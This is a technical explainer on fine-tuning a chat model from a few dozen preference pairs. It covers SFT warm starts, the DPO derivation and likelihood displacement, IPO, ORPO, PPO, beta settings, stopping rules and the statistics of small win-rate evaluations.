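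The rejected replies could have corrected some of this, but the warm start never uses them. Suppose that of 40 pairs, both replies open by thanking the customer in 29, neither does in 3, and only one does in 8. In 7 of those 8, the owner picks the reply without the thanks. That is a fairly clear preference, yet 30 of the 40 preferred replies still open with thanks. A model that imitates them perfectly will thank the customer in 75% of its drafts, down from about 83% before training, so SFT reduces the thanks but by far too little.

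Imitating preferred replies from a different model can also damage abilities unrelated to the task. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* describes training several models with LoRA on other models' answers to everyday chat requests. The trained models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions, but some did much worse on mathematics, especially on hard problems that need long reasoning. Weak teachers were only part of the cause, because Qwen models also lost ability after imitating the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

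The researchers tentatively blame an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Qwen models normally set out mathematics with formatted equations and headings, but they stopped after imitating a small Llama model that seldom does. They seem to have kept the underlying ability, because a little further training on chat replies they had written before imitating Llama usually restored most of their performance, even though those replies were unrelated to the mathematics tests. A model trained on its own replies, written under an instruction to talk like a pirate, lost little except some points on following instructions, where the pirate style itself broke the rules. If the owner wants help from a stronger model, it is therefore safer to have the owner's model first rewrite the stronger model's text in its own words, or to mix in some of its own replies to general requests.

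Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, found more generally that how much a model forgets depends on how far fine-tuning moves its output distribution on the new task, and that SFT can move it arbitrarily far. Perfectly imitating the owner's unedited winners would move it very little, so the danger for the owner comes from training past that point.

### Settings for 40 replies

Training should be short and change the model only a little. One to three epochs, or passes through the training data, is a reasonable starting point. With 40 replies and 8 per update, each epoch has 5 updates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate, which makes each update smaller, greatly reduced the loss of general abilities while the model did about as well on the new task. It didn't prevent the loss in every case. LoRA with narrow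 matrices also limits what training can change.

The usual way to decide when to stop is to hold out some of the replies, say 8 of the 40, and measure the loss on them after each epoch. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is memorising. To use all 40 replies in the final run, the owner can first do five runs, each holding out a different 8, and then train on the full set for the number of epochs that worked best on average.

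Held-out loss is much worse at showing that the warm start has worked. Even a model that imitated the preferred replies perfectly would improve the log-probability of a new one by only 0.19 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across replies. With 8 held-out replies, the standard error of that average is 0.18, so the improvement is hard to distinguish from zero. The loss can also fall for a reason unrelated to the owner's preferences. Chat software often samples in a way that favours the most likely tokens, so the drafts are more predictable than samples from the model's full distribution, and SFT on them makes the model more predictable whichever drafts the owner chose. The win rate on new e-mails is a better test, provided the owner doesn't know which model wrote which draft, though a successful warm start on unedited winners should give a win rate of only about 60%.

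## Second stage: training on the comparisons

The warm start does not use the owner's 40 rejected replies. Even a model that imitated the preferred replies perfectly would beat the original model only two times in three. Preference refinement trains on both replies in each pair. The usual method, DPO, has the same goal as reinforcement learning against a reward model, but some algebra makes the separate reward model unnecessary.

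### From a reward to a loss

Suppose the owner already had a score $r(x,y)$ for every possible reply. The goal is a model $p$ whose replies score highly without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

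The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Without the KL penalty, the best model would always give the top-scoring reply.

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the whole objective is $-\beta$ times the average of $\log \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}$. The denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all replies, so the next step is to divide it by its sum, $Z(x)$, which gives a proper distribution:

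$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is largest when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ maximizes the objective. If the reference model has only two possible replies, each with probability 50%, and their scores differ by 1, then $p^*$ gives the higher-scoring reply a probability of 73% when $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% when $\beta = 0.1$.

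Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Both replies answer the same e-mail, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Training then puts the model $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$ and makes the owner's choices as probable as possible. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is:

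$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin. The reference model never changes, so the owner can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory use by about half. For 40 pairs, there are 80 numbers to store.

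### What an update does

The gradient of the loss shows which way each update pushes:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the term in brackets pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected reply down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is larger the more wrong the model is about the pair. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the model shifts towards the rejected reply, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

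The table follows one pair with beta at 0.1. Changes in log-probability are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

| | Change in preferred reply | Change in rejected reply | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Outcome A | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Outcome B | −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

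The starting loss is ln 2, the loss of a coin toss. Outcomes A and B have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the 20-nat gap between the two changes. But in outcome B, the reply the owner chose is about 150 times less likely than before.

### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

Outcome B is common and is called likelihood displacement. When the preferred reply loses probability, other replies must gain it, and these may be just as good or much worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where the probability goes, starting with the smallest possible case of one prompt and two one-word answers.

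In one experiment, three models were trained to agree or disagree with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of that probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

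A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose one number inside the model controls how positive its answer is. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the raw score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raises the number, because "Never" loses more than "No". If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", raising the number by 2 leaves it at 24% "No" and 76% "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the words that gain most lie in the direction, within the model's representations, from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

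Their larger experiment resembles the repair shop's, because the models wrote both responses in each pair. The aim was to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, and refusals counted as better than compliance. But after DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training mostly compared one refusal with another, because both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

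The main cause was similarity between the two responses in the model's internal representations. A score based on those representations predicted which pairs would cause displacement, while the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not. In pairs with a high score, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. The shop owner's pairs may be at risk too, because the owner chose the shorter reply in 34 of 40. If the same mechanism applies, some of the lost probability could go to replies even shorter than the ones the owner chose, including replies that leave out the price.

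Later work has added detail without settling why preferred replies can become less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair had the intended effect but also raised the probability of other replies with a similar meaning. With many pairs, this spillover may lower the probability of some preferred replies. In models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred response's probability rose briefly, then fell as training continued. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists similar pairs as a suspected cause, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL penalty that would prevent the drop.

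### Why the loss is never satisfied with 40 pairs

A small dataset makes it easy for the model to fit every pair, and nothing in the DPO loss stops training once it has. But a small dataset doesn't cause displacement by itself. Razin and colleagues note that adding examples can make displacement worse, for instance when the preferred reply to one e-mail resembles the rejected reply to another.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose the owner would choose one reply over another 80% of the time. With a single judgment, the data contain one win and no losses, an observed preference of 100%. Under Bradley-Terry, a 100% preference requires an infinite score difference, so the model that minimizes that loss gives the rejected reply a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta.

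With beta at 0.1, reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 takes a gap of 46 nats, and every further tenfold reduction takes about 23 more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a real preference of 85% corresponds to a gap of only 17.3 nats.

If the model attended only to length, the owner's six exceptions would limit how far the margins could grow. It would get those six pairs wrong, and its average loss on the 40 pairs could not fall below 0.42. But a model with LoRA matrices has more than enough capacity to memorise the six exceptions, after which all 40 margins can grow together. An average training loss well below 0.42 therefore means that the model has either learned why the owner made the exceptions or memorised them, and the only way to find out which is to test it on new e-mails.

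Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO gave all the probability to the response that won both its comparisons. They also point out that when there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will never win, and DPO pushes their probability towards zero. The owner's rejected replies are in this position, because each appears in only one comparison and loses it.

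### Giving the margin a target

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. A pair that has reached 20 nats, like both outcomes in the table, is past the target, so training shrinks its gap. In the three-response test, IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. The same beta has a different meaning in the two methods. IPO would need a beta of about 0.03 to set the target at 17.3 nats, the gap that an 85% preference justifies.

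IPO limits the gap but doesn't fix the log-probability of either reply. If the preferred reply falls by 5 nats and the rejected one by 10, the gap equals its target of 5 and the loss is zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model with the lowest possible IPO loss can be arbitrarily far from its reference when the pairs leave some responses out. IPO also caused displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

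Conservative DPO, which Lambert also describes, assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are the wrong way round:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped, the target margin is 1.39, or a gap of 13.9 nats at a beta of 0.1. The loss suits a small dataset because the owner can estimate $\varepsilon$ by judging a few pairs twice. But it also depends only on the gap, so it does not prevent displacement.

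### Holding up the preferred replies

An added SFT term works on the preferred reply directly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this version, where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the log-probability of the preferred solution. It reports training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on mathematics problems, using pairs in which one solution reached the right answer and the other didn't. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the GSM8K test problems with the extra term and 61.8% without it. The log-probability of the preferred solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it.

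For the owner's replies of about 150 tokens, the SFT term is weak at first. With $\alpha$ at 1, as in that experiment, its gradient on the preferred reply's log-probability is 1/150, or 0.0067, compared with 0.05 for DPO. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows and falls below the SFT term's at a margin of about 2.6. The SFT term's gradient stays constant, so after that it mostly drives the model to memorise the preferred replies. The term protects against displacement, but the owner still has to decide when to stop training by some other means.

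Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but that removing pairs with similar responses worked better. They kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, and got comparable results when keeping up to 15%. The same filter would leave the owner with only two to six pairs, so it makes more sense to avoid pairs with similar responses when collecting the data.

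### What beta does in practice

For a preference of known strength, beta has a clear effect. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the ratio that perfect training would produce when a share $a$ of judgments favour $y_w$:

$$\frac{p^*(y_w\mid x)}{p^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

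Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the gap for an 85% preference from 17.3 nats to 3.5. When the estimate of $a$ from the data is 1, the optimal gap is infinite at any beta, so the actual gap depends on when training stops.

Beta also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it permits a larger change while making each update weaker. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models this by assuming that a pair stops having any effect once its gradient falls below a tolerance $\tau$. The gap at that point is:

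$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is no more than twice $\tau$, even the first update is too weak and the model doesn't move. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the formula gives these gaps:

| Beta | Gap when training stalls (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 |

An owner who lowers beta to get a stronger effect could therefore get no effect. The experiments behind this model used plain gradient descent. Adam, the more common optimiser, rescales gradients automatically, which should reduce this problem.

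Experiments with much larger datasets do show that a low beta can be harmful. In *GAW-PO* (2026), standard DPO did best with beta near 0.02 and got sharply worse below that. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs and found that confident false statements became steadily more common as beta fell. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes earlier evidence that no single value suits every pair, since easy pairs need a high beta to avoid overfitting and hard ones need a low beta to have any effect. The owner can't measure such differences reliably with 40 pairs. Leaving beta at the usual 0.1 and limiting the number of updates is simpler than searching for a better value.

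### When to stop

Early stopping keeps the margins finite under any of these losses, but the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs may be a poor guide to when to stop. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that this rule picked a model with a lower win rate than others from the same run, and that higher held-out loss often went with better win rates. With only eight held-out pairs, the loss estimate would also be very noisy.

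The average margin and the average log-probability of the preferred replies, both measured on the training pairs, are easier to use. The margin needn't go much beyond 1.4 to 1.7, the range that fits a judge who is consistent 80% to 85% of the time. If the log-probability drops below its value at the start of the stage, displacement has begun, and the owner should go back to an earlier checkpoint or add an SFT term.

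Chen and colleagues offer some support for stopping early. They measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its reference. They went in opposite directions once the model had moved too far away, so a better fit to the pairs no longer meant better writing.

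### Behaviour the model almost never produces

In theory, DPO can make a rare style common. With beta at 0.1, an 85% preference for one reply over another multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 34 million, whereas imitating the preferred replies can at most double a reply's probability. But the comparisons have to contain the style. If the model uses it once in 1,000 replies, the owner's 80 drafts will probably include no example of it, so no term in the loss will involve it.

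The owner could write the missing examples and pair each one with a draft from the model, but DPO can lower its loss on these pairs without making the owner's text likely. Suppose the model gives the owner's text a log-probability of −200 and its own draft −60. Pushing the draft down to −80 produces a margin of 2, even if the owner's text stays at −200. The model will avoid that draft without learning to write like the owner. SFT directly raises the probability of the owner's text, so written examples need a warm start or an added SFT term.

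Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) saw a related effect in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* when the pairs came from a source other than the model. After DPO alone, 55.4% of responses were safe. Running SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the share to 71.8%. This supports a warm start on unfamiliar text, though it has little bearing on drafts that the model wrote itself.

Even when the preferred reply is in the data, DPO often leaves it less likely than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, and that DPO rarely corrected a pair the reference model had ranked wrongly. Suppose a preferred reply that includes a price starts with a log-probability of −90, and a rejected reply without one starts at −40. To reverse their order, training must raise the preferred reply's log-probability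 by more than 50 nats relative to the rejected one's, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007.

This is less bad than it sounds, because longer replies have lower log-probabilities regardless of quality. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. The owner needs more drafts that mention prices, and many different wordings would be acceptable.

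### One stage instead of two

If DPO needs an SFT term anyway, the warm start may be unnecessary. Pang and colleagues applied their combined loss to the original chat model and to a copy that had already been through SFT on the preferred solutions. Both solved 73.1% of the test problems. Without the SFT term, the warm-started model solved only 60.3%, and the log-probability of the preferred solutions fell more during DPO than it did without a warm start. A warm start therefore doesn't replace the SFT term, because DPO can undo what the model gained from the warm start.

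Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also drops the reference model. It starts from the observation that SFT on preferred responses raises rejected ones too, since both are plausible answers in the same style. Its loss adds a penalty for this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{q(y)}{1-q(y)}$$

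Here $q(y)$ is the typical probability of a token in the response, calculated as the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The SFT part makes the preferred response more likely, and the second part widens the gap between it and the rejected one. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.25, so the model learned mostly by imitating the preferred responses. SimPO, which Lambert also covers, likewise drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, but it has a target margin and no SFT term.

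Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, a base model with 2.7 billion weights, on the large UltraFeedback dataset. An LLM judge preferred the ORPO model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 71.8% of the time, against 50.6% for SFT followed by DPO. However, these models had to learn to answer requests at all, which the shop owner's model can already do, and they had a large dataset to learn from. With only 40 pairs, dropping the reference model also removes a useful check on how far training has moved the model.

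For comparisons between the model's own drafts, the best choice on this evidence is probably a single stage of DPO with an SFT term, starting from the original model. The reference model is then the one that wrote the drafts, and the owner has one run to monitor instead of two. However, none of these experiments used a few dozen pairs. Lambert also argues that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. A separate warm start makes more sense when the owner has written or edited the preferred replies.

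### Reinforcement learning with 40 comparisons

Reinforcement learning against a reward model has one clear advantage over DPO. It samples new responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the only comparison ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has a probability of zero, even if the first has 0.1 and the third has 0.9. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning rules this out, because the reference model never produces the third response.

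Their experiments also favoured reinforcement learning. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this purpose. On a dialogue dataset with 170,000 comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and judged the rest ties. On difficult programming problems, the PPO model solved 22.4% and the DPO model none, although the reward there came from running the code, not from a model of human preferences.

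Getting these results took careful tuning. With batches of 64, basic PPO reduced the share of introductory programming problems that the model solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. After three changes, including much larger batches, the share rose to 44.4%. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a good model but not the best one. Although he thinks most large laboratories can afford the extra engineering for a better one, a shop owner usually can't.

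The reward model is the bigger obstacle. With thousands of features and only 40 comparisons, its errors would be large, and reinforcement learning would push the language model toward replies that it scores too highly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the imperfect fit of reward models in practice is often a hidden benefit when data are scarce. It keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty remains effective. DPO loses this protection. A reward model that used only length and whether the reply mentions a price would have the same benefit. It could also score drafts the owner never judged, written in reply to thousands of old e-mails.

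## Experiments comparing the two stages

The argument for a single stage of DPO with an SFT term was based on experiments with thousands of preference pairs. Two studies from 2026 used fewer than 100 pairs, and two larger studies measured what each stage adds. The smallest studies also had the smallest tests, so their results have wide margins of error.

### What a small test can show

Suppose the owner's new model wins 16 of 24 comparisons with the old one. The measured win rate is 67%, yet a model no better than the old one would do at least this well 8% of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that fit the result reasonably well. For $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons, the 95% Wilson interval is:

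$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(w + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{w(n-w)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right), \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Wins | Measured win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 24 | 67% | 47% to 82% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 134 of 200 | 67% | 60% to 73% |

A new model that wins 16 of 24 comparisons could still be slightly worse than the old one, but the same win rate over 200 comparisons would rule that out. If the owner errs 20% of the time, a warm start on unedited winners can be expected to reach a true win rate of about 60% at most. The owner would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%.

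The more familiar interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*), these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals, computed by randomly resampling the results, were also too narrow. If the new model won all 24 comparisons, the standard-error interval would run from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would start at 86%.

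All these formulas assume that the comparisons are independent. Three comparisons based on the same e-mail are not independent, because if the e-mail suits the new model, that model tends to win all three. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play games, accounted for shared prompts and got intervals that were wider by a median factor of 4.1. The owner will learn more from one draft for each of 50 e-mails than from five drafts for each of ten.

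### Random seeds and LLM judges

A confidence interval computed over the test e-mails accounts for which e-mails were sampled, but not for variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the same model three times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting LoRA values and the order of the examples. On a 1,000-question test in Greek, the three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the recipe. They calculated that detecting a true difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each recipe. They trained on tens of thousands of examples, so the exact figures may not apply to training on 40 pairs.

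The preference stage adds its own random variation. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs of KTO, a method that learns from responses labelled good or bad without pairing them, started from the same SFT model and used the same data. One answered 35.0% of 200 questions correctly and the other 41.5%. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), five DPO runs averaged 49.8% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. ORPO averaged 4.1 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of methods tested.

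One remedy is to measure the change from SFT to DPO separately for each seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) did this for a model trained to describe internal activations in words. Over five seeds, DPO raised the model's main score by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A second stage can therefore produce a gain much larger than its variation across seeds.

LLM judges introduce errors that more comparisons won't remove. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the new model's real wins but only 70% of the old model's. If the two models are equally good, the new one will still appear to win 60% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a sample of pairs judged by both people and the model:

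$$\text{true win rate} = \frac{\text{measured win rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of the new model's real wins that the judge identifies correctly (0.9 in the example), and $q_0$ is the same share for the old model (0.7). The formula gives the correct win rate of 50%, but both shares are estimates. In tests by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), this correction gave intervals with average widths of 0.76 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other corrections gave narrower intervals. *Preference Leakage* (2025) identifies another problem, which is that a judge is biased towards models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model.

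### Dividing a budget between the stages

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) made the most thorough comparison of the stages in *Balancing the Budget*, with more than 1,000 training runs. They used LoRA to train base models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, counting each demonstration or comparison as one example. They allotted all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget to SFT and the rest to DPO.

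The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged the first two by comparing the model's responses with reference responses, and automatic tests scored the other two.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more data, the best results came from using a larger share of it for preference comparisons. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter of them used for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO.

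Skipping SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. Base models often answered a problem with a bare number, even when the instructions asked for numbered steps, and DPO alone did little to change this. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from a model trained on 10,000 comparisons. The model had begun to write out some reasoning, but it didn't keep to the required format, and its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. One answer repeated the same pointless sum so that it appeared five times in a row.

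A little SFT largely solved this cold-start problem. When the first 10% of the budget went to SFT, the answers followed the format and averaged 446 characters. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT was enough to improve results on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. Lowering beta also helped slightly in mathematics.

This result is of limited direct use to the shop owner, who has only a few dozen judgments. Ten percent of 10,000 is 1,000 demonstrations, and even the smallest warm start in that experiment used 100. The owner's model also doesn't have the same cold-start problem, because it already answers e-mails in roughly the right form. Finally, the demonstrations came from people or from a stronger model, so SFT on them could teach the base model things it rarely did, which SFT on the owner's unedited winners can't do.

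The training settings may also help explain why SFT did better than DPO on small budgets. Both stages made two passes through their data in batches of 16, so 100 examples allowed only about 13 updates. DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. That ratio is common and works well with thousands of pairs, but 13 such small updates may hardly have changed the model. The experiments don't show how DPO would have done with more passes.

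In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, every demonstration took the place of a comparison. The shop owner's 40 comparisons already include 40 preferred replies that can serve as demonstrations, so the owner has to choose only if there is extra time, which could go to marking more pairs or writing replies. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a human comparison. The ratio is probably higher for the owner, since marking a pair takes half a minute and writing a good reply takes several minutes.

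### Two studies with fewer than 100 pairs

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 2019 base model with 124 million weights, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each preference pair, Shakespeare's continuation was the preferred response and one of the model's attempts was the rejected one, so nobody had to judge the responses. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a text shares with the original, on a scale of 0 to 100.

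| DPO pairs | Sonnets used for SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97, from the SFT sonnets | All 131 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65, from other sonnets | Half | 41.46 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325, five for each of 65 other sonnets | Half | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

These gains are tiny. The largest, 0.28, equals the standard deviation of the scores Feng and Yang got when they sampled repeatedly from a single SFT model. They also reported the best of eight DPO epochs. If each epoch's score came from one round of sampling, picking the highest would add about 0.4 on average even if DPO had no effect. These scores came from only 12 test poems, and overlap with Shakespeare's exact wording is a poor measure of a new line's quality.

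In the third row, using five times as many pairs did not help, because no epoch of DPO scored above the starting point. Feng and Yang attribute this to repeating the same 65 prompts with slightly different rejected continuations. This suggests that the owner would gain more from ten new e-mails than from ten more draft replies to the old ones.

In the same study, the warm start made little difference on a task where GPT-2 was trained on 283,000 labelled examples to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. SFT reached 89.9% accuracy, DPO without a warm start 89.5%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%, in one run each. Displacement can occur in open-ended writing but not on this task, because there are only two possible answers and lowering the probability of the wrong one raises that of the right one.

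The second study, Qian's (2026) *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, found a much larger effect. Qian trained a model to write Chinese essays with fewer of the stock phrases and repetitions typical of AI text. After DPO on 89 pairs, the model won 18 comparisons with its pre-DPO version, lost 2 and tied 4. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 83.3%, with a reported interval of 70.8% to 93.8%.

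Qian did not use a warm start. The starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B further pretrained on 50 million tokens of text, wrote both responses in every pair. This is close to the owner's situation, except that the labels came from another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which judged each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. Qian kept only the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed, so the labels are more consistent than a person's would usually be.

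The same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also judged the final test, so the 83.3% shows that DPO taught the small model to match GLM-5.3-Flash's preferences, which may differ from people's. Qian had checked the judge on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got them all right, but this shows only that it can judge obvious cases correctly.

The interval is also too narrow. The 24 comparisons came from eight prompts, but the reported limits are about what resampling individual comparisons would give, which treats all 24 as independent. In the worst case, the three comparisons for each prompt always agree, and there are only eight independent results. The 95% Wilson interval for a rate of 83% with eight results is 49% to 96%. The correct interval is probably wider than the reported one and narrower than this one, so the improvement is likely real, but its size is very uncertain.

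Some of DPO's win came from removing repetition. The starting model often got stuck repeating itself, and DPO eliminated the problem completely. The judge gave this reason most often for its choices. A larger model would seldom have the problem, which leaves less room for such a large win. The essays also shrank from a median of 237 characters to 151, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had picked the shorter response in 68% of the training pairs.

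Extending the data to 240 pairs made this worse. Plain DPO cut the median length to 75 characters, and Qian rejected the model without a blind test. Adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.1 brought the median back to 156 characters and gave a win rate of 77%, while a weight of 0.3 removed the new style. The model trained on 240 pairs won 48% of direct comparisons with the one trained on 89, so the extra pairs brought no visible improvement. All 240 pairs came from the same 24 prompts, which fits the result for the sonnets.

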